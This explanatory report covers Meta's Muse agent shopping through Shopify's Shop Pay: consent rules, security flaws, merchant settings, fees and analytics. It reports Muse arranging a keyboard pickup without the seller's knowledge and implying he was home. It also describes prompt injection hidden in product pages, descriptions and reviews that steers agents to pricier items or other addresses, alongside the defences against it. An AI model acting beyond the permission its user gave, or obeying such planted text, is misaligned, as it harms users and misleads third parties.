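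Muse can do more under a standing permission than a user expects. Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in Toronto, had allowed Muse to reply to messages. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that in late September Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard from Robb's building without his knowledge. Muse's reply suggested that Robb was at home, but he was away, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes before leaving without the keyboard. Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before it agreed to a visit.

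Muse had permission to send the messages, and nobody spent any money, so a rule about purchases would not have helped. The same thing could happen to a buyer. Muse might agree a price or a collection time with a private seller, and the user would not get to decide until it was time to pay. They could still refuse, but the seller would already be expecting them.

The rule is also ambiguous, because "each purchase" could mean different things. Buying shoes from one Shopify store and socks from another takes two checkouts, and Meta could ask the user to approve them together or separately. A subscription needs one approval but leads to many charges. Such repeated charges are less likely with Shop Pay, since Shopify's direct checkout excludes subscriptions.

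Requiring approval for every purchase is sensible. Most people buy things less often than they send messages, and the money at stake gives them a reason to read the request. But someone who has approved a dozen emails that morning may approve a purchase just as quickly, particularly if the requests look alike.

### Three rules about consent

A Shop Pay purchase in Muse could fall under Meta's rule for Muse, as well as Shopify's and UCP's rules for agents in general.

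| | Meta | Shopify | UCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | The user approves each purchase | The buyer reviews the checkout summary and confirms | The buyer reviews and places the order on a trusted screen with fixed behaviour |
| Exception | None in the rule GeekRadar reports | A spending budget that the buyer sets in Shop | A signed authorisation under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which an agent can issue within the buyer's limits |
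| Main safeguard | Sentinel holds back the order | Shop Pay checks the order against the buyer's confirmation or budget | With AP2, a signature tied to the contents of the checkout |

Meta, Shopify and UCP all start from the position that a person sees the finished order and agrees to it before any money moves. They also keep the final check away from the AI model that did the shopping. Meta gives that check to Sentinel, Shopify lets buyers set budgets in its own app, and UCP calls for a screen that the model doesn't write.

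Shop and Meta have different rules on whether a user can consent to a purchase in advance. A budget set in Shop could cover a purchase without another request, but Meta's rule would still require the user to approve it. An order has to satisfy both companies, so Meta's stricter rule would apply and the budget would only limit spending.

It could be more annoying if Shop Pay required its own confirmation after the user had approved the order in Muse, because the user would have to agree twice to buy one pair of shoes. This would add to the problem of too many requests. Meta and Shopify could avoid it by linking the user's Shop account to Muse, or by using Shop Pay's own confirmation screen as the approval request.

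Sentinel's notification might also meet UCP's requirement by itself. It would have to show the order in a fixed format, with figures from the store, and let the user place the order from there.

UCP's normal rule is the hardest to enforce, because the store can't see what was on the buyer's screen. The store has to trust the company that runs the agent unless the wallet checks the buyer's confirmation or the order carries a signed authorisation.

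### Hidden instructions

An AI agent reads web pages as text, and an attacker can put instructions in that text. This is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker could use text that human visitors can't see on a product page to tell AI agents to choose the most expensive model or send the order to a different address. The agent may have trouble distinguishing these instructions from its user's.

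Meta has published a guideline for this problem called the Agents Rule of Two. Under it, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in one session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. The three abilities are reading untrustworthy content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that shops on the open web needs all three because it reads strangers' pages, holds the user's address and places orders, so under Meta's guideline it should not buy things without one of these safeguards.

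Muse also has defences that act before a purchase reaches the user. Sheasha writes that Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, and that separate models and classifiers inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. Mathrubhumi reports that tests before launch found prompt injection could still occasionally get past the guardrails.

Meta also pays outsiders to find weaknesses through its bug bounty programme, which it opened to everyone on launch day. Valid reports can earn up to $300,000, and a successful prompt injection that affects a single user can earn up to $130,000. Such a large reward for an attack on one person suggests that Meta takes the problem seriously, but users can't tell from it how often such attacks succeed.

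The user's approval works well against some of these attacks and poorly against others. A wrong delivery address or an extra item should be visible in a complete request. But if hidden text causes Muse to rank one pair of shoes as the best under $100, the request will look normal, because the manipulation happened earlier, when Muse chose the product.

Muse can also make mistakes when no one is attacking it. In October, Meta released newer models for AI agents, called Muse Wonder. It acknowledges that they make errors in multi-step reasoning and recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. A shop will usually take back unworn shoes but may not refund a concert ticket. Requiring approval for every purchase means Muse doesn't have to determine which ones can be reversed.

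### Security flaws since launch

Researchers have found flaws that could have let attackers get around these protections rather than trick Muse into misusing them.

The security flaw most relevant to approvals was in Muse's Mac app. The security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed it on 21 September (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Malware already running on a person's Mac could redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token used to control the agent. Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Meta fixed the app within a day.

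Wardle's demonstration, as Columbus describes it, did not include a purchase. But the flaw matters for purchases because the approval system assumes that the person answering the request is the user. If an attacker can control Muse as though they were the user, they might be able to approve their own orders. Confirmation in a separate app, such as the Shop app or the buyer's banking app, would be a useful second barrier.

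Another researcher used the bounty programme to report a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of The Information's original story, reports that Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning may make people more careful about what they connect, but it doesn't help them recognise an attack.

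Meta also had to fix a flaw in the isolation of the virtual machines just before launch. The flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). In a "VM escape", someone breaks out of their own virtual machine into the systems around it. The flaw still matters because isolation is central to Meta's case for trusting Muse.

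None of these reports describes a criminal using a flaw to buy something, but they show that the software implementing a sensible design can still have mistakes.

### What Meta can still see

According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, a Meta vice-president of engineering, told Wired that Meta's policies don't allow it to look inside users' virtual machines, but that it could technically do so. For now, the privacy of a shopping conversation therefore depends partly on Meta following those policies.

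Meta plans to change this with Muse Confidential VM, which will encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. It will run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. In September, Meta said it would introduce it "later this year". GeekRadar's article on the British launch doesn't mention it, which is weak evidence that it had not arrived by 24 November. Users can't assume they have it unless Muse indicates that they do.

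The encrypted version would not hide a purchase from Shopify or the merchant, which would still need their own records of the order. It is also unclear how Meta will treat data that leaves the virtual machine for the AI model to process. Encrypting the machine protects the data on it, but messages sent to a model elsewhere would need separate protection.

### What a structured checkout makes safer

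If Muse uses a structured Shop Pay checkout, some of these risks should be smaller than when it fills in a web form.

Structured checkout most clearly improves the match between what the user approves and what they pay. On a web page, Muse has to find the total itself and might miss a delivery charge or a ticked box for parcel insurance. In a structured checkout, the store supplies the charges, and Shop Pay checks the total to catch later changes.

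Shop Pay also reduces the threat from fake shops. A browser agent can type card details into any convincing form, although a single-use card from Link limits the damage. A fake shop couldn't use a Shop token unless it was set up to take Shop Pay. A dishonest merchant could still open a Shopify store, so the token makes payment details harder to steal but doesn't guarantee that the order will arrive.

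Attackers have fewer places to hide instructions because Muse doesn't need to read a whole web page to check out. But merchants write the product titles and descriptions in Shopify Catalog, and an attacker could put instructions there too. Muse may also have read reviews and other websites before it chose a product, and instructions hidden in those could do harm before checkout begins.

A structured checkout doesn't protect users who approve a purchase without reading the details, or whose Muse session an attacker has taken over. It could make careless approval a little more common, because one-tap purchases give people less time to notice that the size is wrong.

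### Whether people will let an agent spend their money

Techlicious, a consumer technology site, describes an agent that can spend money and act for its user as a much bigger risk than an app that only stores data. Many shoppers seem to agree, and the consumer distrust that Sataua reported is discouraging for Meta. But letting AI spend one's money could mean giving an agent a monthly budget or letting it fill in a checkout that the user approves, and someone might refuse the first and still be happy with the second. Muse offers the second, so a survey would need separate questions about each to be a good guide to it.

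Early use of Muse is more encouraging for Meta. Zuckerberg says shopping is the most common use, which suggests that a good number of people have been willing to approve purchases. But he did not say what share of users had bought anything, and people who install a personal agent in its first weeks are probably more trusting than the average shopper.

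## What changes for the merchant

A merchant may start selling through Muse without doing anything. If a Shopify store is eligible, the default settings share its products with Meta and let customers complete purchases in Muse. The merchant still has to deliver orders and deal with any problems, but the buyer may never visit the shop's website.

Shopify documents these arrangements for Meta as a sales channel and for AI services in general. It treated Muse as part of the Meta channel in its launch post, so these arrangements very probably apply to Shop Pay orders from Muse. Neither Shopify nor Meta has published merchant rules specifically for Muse.

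### How a store joins

Shopify calls its programme for selling through AI services Agentic Storefronts. The default setting, "Allow Shopify to manage for me", turns on every available AI service and enrols the store in any that Shopify adds later, according to Bily's *Shopify AI channels*, a software vendor's guide to the settings.

The default setting also commits merchants to contracts. Under Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026), a merchant accepts each AI service's own terms for as long as that service is on. Meta's terms are an addendum to its Seller Agreement. When Shopify adds a new service, merchants accept that service's terms by continuing to take part. A shop owner who has never opened the settings page may therefore have an agreement with Meta to which Shopify is not a party.

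For a small shop, this is probably still better than applying to each AI service and sending it a separate product list. It is riskier for merchants with unusual requirements, because they have to notice the setting before an unsuitable order arrives.

Businesses whose stores don't run on Shopify can join through its Agentic plan. The Paypers reports that the plan makes their products visible in the same AI services as Shopify merchants' products. According to Shopify's *Online store access with the Agentic plan*, product links still lead to the business's existing website.

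### Catalog access and direct checkout

A merchant who turns off the default can control catalog access and direct checkout separately. Purva describes the first two combinations below for Meta, and the third is an inference.

| Catalog access | Direct checkout | What a Muse user should experience |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Muse can find the shoes in Shopify Catalog and place the order in the chat |
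| On | Off | Muse can find the shoes, but the user pays on the merchant's website |
| Off | On or off | Muse's catalog search does not return the shoes, so the user cannot order them from its results |

Bily notes that after a merchant turns off catalog access, Shopify can take up to seven days to stop sharing the data, and that AI services may still find the products by reading the shop's website. Merchants can block individual AI services, but they can't leave Shopify Catalog altogether. Shopify keeps their products in the catalog for other uses, such as its own Shop app.

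Bily reports that Meta, like Google's AI services, can get product data from an existing Shopify sales channel instead of the catalog. A merchant who already sends products to Facebook and Instagram may therefore need to check that channel too.

Shopify's licence to use a shop's photographs and descriptions, which it can pass on to AI services, continues after the merchant leaves the programme. The terms don't specify when an AI service must delete its copies.

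### Does "Meta" mean Muse?

The channel in Shopify's settings is called Meta and probably covers more than Muse. Shopify's terms already included the Meta addendum on 7 July, two months before Muse launched. That spring, Shopify also described plans for checkout in certain Meta services, including adverts.

The underlying Seller Agreement is also broad. It includes Meta's *Onsite Checkout Payments Features Terms and Conditions*, which cover payment features in any product from Meta's companies. The addendum could narrow that scope for Shopify merchants.

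Some purchases on Meta's services use other arrangements. Stripe runs a one-click checkout for Facebook adverts that uses payment details saved with Meta. Merchants turn it on in their Stripe settings. According to Purva, Shopify merchants who want shoppable adverts still need the older Facebook and Instagram sales channel. Advice about "Meta checkout" may be out of date. IndieMade's *Meta Checkout Changes* explains that Meta ended its previous checkout on Facebook and Instagram in September 2025 and began sending buyers to merchants' own websites.

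Turning off direct checkout for Meta might affect Facebook and Instagram as well as Muse. An order that Shopify attributes to Meta may not have come from Muse, so a merchant can't tell from the label alone that the customer paid with Shop Pay there.

### Which stores and products qualify

Direct checkout on Meta was limited to US customers as of September, so the merchant must sell to the US. According to Purva, the merchant does not have to be based there. A Canadian shoe shop that ships to American customers could qualify if it meets the other conditions.

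Klaviyo's *What is an agentic storefront*, from a marketing software company, lists Shopify's general requirements. The store must:

- sell products that are eligible for Shopify Catalog
- publish complete terms of service and policies on privacy, returns and refunds
- allow guest checkout, so that customers can buy without creating an account at the store.

Meeting these requirements may not be enough, because Shopify has discretion over whether a store may take part, and Meta can set extra conditions.

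Direct checkout on Meta excludes subscriptions, bundles, customisable products and products sold only to businesses. The shoe shop could sell an ordinary pair of running shoes this way, but not a monthly delivery of socks or shoes with the buyer's initials on the heel. Shopify probably left these products out because many of them need extra choices or repeated payments.

### Agents on the merchant's own checkout page

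AI agents can still buy on a merchant's website after the merchant turns off direct checkout. On 28 September, a week after Lütke's announcement, Shopify opened its ordinary checkout page to agents that work in a shopper's browser (McSaveney, 2026, *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*). The change applied automatically, and Shopify's documentation does not describe a way to turn it off.

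Shop Pay checkout uses WebMCP, a proposed web standard that gives an agent a list of named actions, so it doesn't have to guess which button to press. The agent can use these actions to enter discount codes, edit the address, change the delivery method and submit the order after the shopper approves it. The agent can't change the items at checkout or enter a new credit card. It can pay with a card saved in Shop Pay, or the shopper can choose a payment method themselves.

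Muse might use these tools to pay with Shop Pay at stores that have turned off direct checkout. But they don't work on every type of Shopify checkout, and so far only browsers built on Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, support them. It is not known whether Muse's browser does.

Shopify's own tests suggest the tools work well. An agent using them completed all 60 test checkouts in about ten seconds each, while an agent clicking through the page took nearly three times as long and failed four times. The tests used Shopify's test shops, and real shops may be harder to use.

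McSaveney advises merchants to check how their pop-ups, age checks and bot defences affect agents. Walmart, a Muse partner, wanted orders from agents but was blocking agents with a button meant to verify that visitors were human. A spokesperson said the blocks were unintentional.

### From payment to delivery

Shopify lists a direct-checkout order with the merchant's other orders and attributes it to Meta. The merchant can then pack and ship it as usual.

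Under Shopify's terms, the merchant is the seller of record (the business legally responsible for the sale) and is responsible for "all aspects of the transactions" with the customer. The merchant's terms and privacy policy apply to the purchase, alongside Meta's terms with the user.

Shopify may choose to collect and pay the sales tax on a sale through an AI service, but does not promise to. If the customer paid too little tax because of incorrect information, Shopify can recover the difference from the merchant.

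Shopify can also send Meta order status updates to show to the customer. A Muse user might be able to ask where their order is without contacting the shop. If the parcel is late, the merchant still has to resolve the problem.

The merchant has less control over the checkout. An AI service can restyle it and override the shop's branding. Klaviyo writes that shipping and discount rules "run as usual", but Shopify warns in its terms that customised delivery options and supported payment methods may differ from the merchant's own checkout. The terms are the better guide because they set out what Shopify has agreed to provide. A shop that relies on unusual delivery rules may want to place a test order or turn direct checkout off.

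### Refunds and disputes

If a buyer asks for size 9 shoes and Muse orders size 8, the merchant will ship what was ordered, but the buyer will get the wrong shoes. As seller of record, the merchant has to handle the return under its own policy and the law.

Shopify accepts no liability to merchants for what an AI service does. Meta's own terms with merchants determine whether it would cover any of the cost. Merchants will often have to decide whether keeping an unhappy customer is worth the cost of a return.

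Refunding or cancelling an order can also cost the merchant the ordinary transaction fee for Shopify Payments, which Shopify would keep. Shopify would return any special fee it had charged for a sale through an AI service.

Buyers can also ask their bank to reverse a charge, which is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery. Shopify's terms for AI sales don't mention chargebacks separately, but the merchant's responsibility for the transaction presumably includes them.

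Agentic checkout could make some of these disputes harder to settle. If a buyer tells the bank that Muse bought the shoes without permission, proof of delivery doesn't show that the buyer approved the purchase. The best evidence would be the approval in Muse's activity log or the buyer's confirmation in Shop Pay. The buyer, Meta and Shopify may have those records, but it is unclear how the merchant would obtain them.

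### Why website analytics miss the sale

Many shops measure sales with a pixel, a small piece of code on their web pages. When someone opens a page, the code runs in their browser and reports the visit to a service such as Google Analytics. It can also report later steps, including a completed purchase.

In a direct checkout, the buyer doesn't open those pages, so the code doesn't run. Purva reports that Google Analytics and merchants' custom pixels do not record purchases in Meta's direct checkout. Instead, Shopify's checkout sends a server-to-server message when the checkout starts and another when the buyer completes it.

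These messages record the sale but not what led to it. They can't show that the buyer looked at three other pairs or read the returns page, because the buyer did neither on the shop's website. Aimerce, which sells tracking software, says the identifier Google uses to connect a purchase with an advert may not carry over into a checkout inside a Meta app. It also warns that the receiving system must be set up correctly, so merchants' existing reports may not include these orders.

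Shopify's reports can also be misleading. For each AI service, they show sales, orders, website sessions and the website's conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase). But the sales figure combines direct-checkout purchases with purchases by people the service sent to the shop's website.

Suppose Meta sends 100 visitors to a shop's website and two of them buy something, while three other people buy through direct checkout. The website's conversion rate is 2%. A merchant who divides all five orders by the 100 visits gets 5%, which makes the website look much more effective than it is.

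Bily adds that a channel's total doesn't show how many of its sales are additional, since some of those five buyers might have found the shop anyway. Merchants with headless stores, which use separate software for the pages customers see, don't yet get these performance reports.

### What the merchant pays

Shopify charges no extra selling fee for direct checkout on Meta, according to Purva, but ordinary payment-processing fees apply. Website Builder Expert's *Will You Maximize Your Shopify Sales With Agentic Commerce* gives 2.9% plus 30 cents as a typical starting rate for businesses on Shopify's Agentic plan. A Shopify merchant's rate may differ, but this one gives a rough idea of the cost for the $91.40 shoe order:

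| Charge | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payment processing | About $2.95 | Illustrative rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents |
| Extra Shopify selling fee | $0 | Shopify's documentation for Meta, as of September |
| Meta fee | Unknown | Meta plans a fee but has published no rate |

Shopify currently charges no fee, but its terms allow it to charge for sales through particular AI services and to list the fee in the merchant's settings. It may offer a free trial period first.

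Shopify and Meta have not disclosed the financial terms of their agreement, so it is unclear whether either company pays the other for Muse orders. Shopify's management has said of AI sales, "There's no new fees. There's no separate pricing." *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that this comment was about Shopify's own services for agents, not its agreement with Meta.

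Meta has been open about wanting a share of the sales. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny) reports that Zuckerberg wants to start making that money sooner, through transaction fees and subscriptions.

According to BigCommerce, another store platform, Meta charged transaction fees in its former checkout on Facebook and Instagram but not for orders on the merchant's own website. Meta could make the same distinction in Muse, or it could charge for any sale that Muse helped with, even if the buyer paid on the merchant's website.

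Even a small fee could matter to a shop. If the merchant buys the $80 shoes for $50, $30 is left for its other costs and any profit. A hypothetical 5% fee on the sale price would take $4 of that. This might be a bargain for a shop that usually spends $10 on advertising to win a sale, but it would be a loss if the customer was going to buy from the shop anyway.

### The case that merchants gain sales

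Shopify mainly argues that AI services bring merchants customers they would not otherwise reach. Its *How agentic commerce works* reports that new buyers place orders through AI channels at nearly twice the rate of other channels. In the first quarter of 2026, Shopify stores received eight times as many visits from AI services and nearly 13 times as many orders from AI searches as a year earlier.

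Visitors from AI services also bought something nearly 50% more often than visitors from unpaid search results, according to WebPlanex's *How Shopify Agentic Storefronts Turn AI Chats Into Sales*. But someone who has already compared shoes with an AI assistant may be about to buy when they reach the shop, so the higher rate doesn't prove that the assistant created the demand.

Rijo reports that order growth had fallen to 3.3 times by the third quarter. The lower multiple may still mean more added orders, because the comparison is with a later and probably busier period. For example, growth from 100 orders to 1,300 is 13-fold and adds 1,200 orders, while growth from 1,000 to 3,300 is only 3.3-fold but adds 2,300. Merchants can't tell how large this business has become without the actual number of orders.

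Shopify also argues that AI visits add to ordinary search visits rather than replace them. Its evidence, reported by Ehsan, is that visits from traditional search had grown to 1.3 times their level two years earlier. But the total value of orders on Shopify rose by 29% in a single year, so search visits may well have grown more slowly than the business as a whole, which makes this evidence weaker than it sounds.

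None of these figures separates Muse from other AI services, and the average Muse purchase that Zuckerberg reported doesn't show how much went to Shopify merchants. The last three months of 2026 will be the first full quarter after the Shop Pay announcement, but the results will help only if Shopify or Meta reports Muse orders separately.

### The case that merchants lose contact with customers

Ehsan argues that the merchant keeps the sale but loses the browsing session, the chance to show other products, and the data that helps it advertise to the customer later. A person buying shoes on the shop's website might notice socks or join a loyalty scheme, but in Muse they may see only the shoes they asked for.

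Shopify disagrees, at least in its marketing. Its *Agentic Storefronts* tells merchants "You own the customer relationship" and says that orders arrive in their usual records. This is partly true, since the merchant receives the buyer's name and address and sends the parcel. The shop can still include a note in the box or encourage the buyer to return with good service.

But under Shopify's terms, the merchant's relationship with the buyer is less complete than on the merchant's own website. The option to sign up for marketing emails may differ, as may the handling of abandoned checkouts, which shops often follow up with a reminder. A merchant could have a buyer's email address for the order without permission to send them offers.

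Meta also learns things that the merchant does not, possibly including what the user asked for and which other shops' products Muse considered. Shopify can give Meta customer and order data to process the purchase, provide updates, prevent fraud and comply with the law. These purposes do not include advertising, but the merchant may authorise other uses by accepting Meta's terms.

How much this matters depends on the shop. A merchant selling a well-known running shoe at a good price may lose little, because most buyers already know what they want, but one that relies on advice, accessories or repeat customers has more to lose. The developer site Zectox warns that checkouts inside AI services leave less room for features such as loyalty schemes and suggestions for extra products.

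Merchants can compromise by keeping catalog access on and turning direct checkout off. Muse can then recommend a product, and the buyer visits the shop's website to pay. When Meta ended its earlier checkout, BigCommerce argued that customers sent to a merchant's own site were more likely to return directly. BigCommerce sells software for such sites, so it has an interest in this being true, but the argument is reasonable. However, some buyers will give up when they have to leave the chat.

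For most eligible shops, leaving direct checkout on is a reasonable choice while there is no extra fee. The decision gets harder if Meta starts charging, particularly for shops that make little profit on each sale. Merchants can prepare by recording how many buyers from Meta are new and how many later return to the shop's own website.
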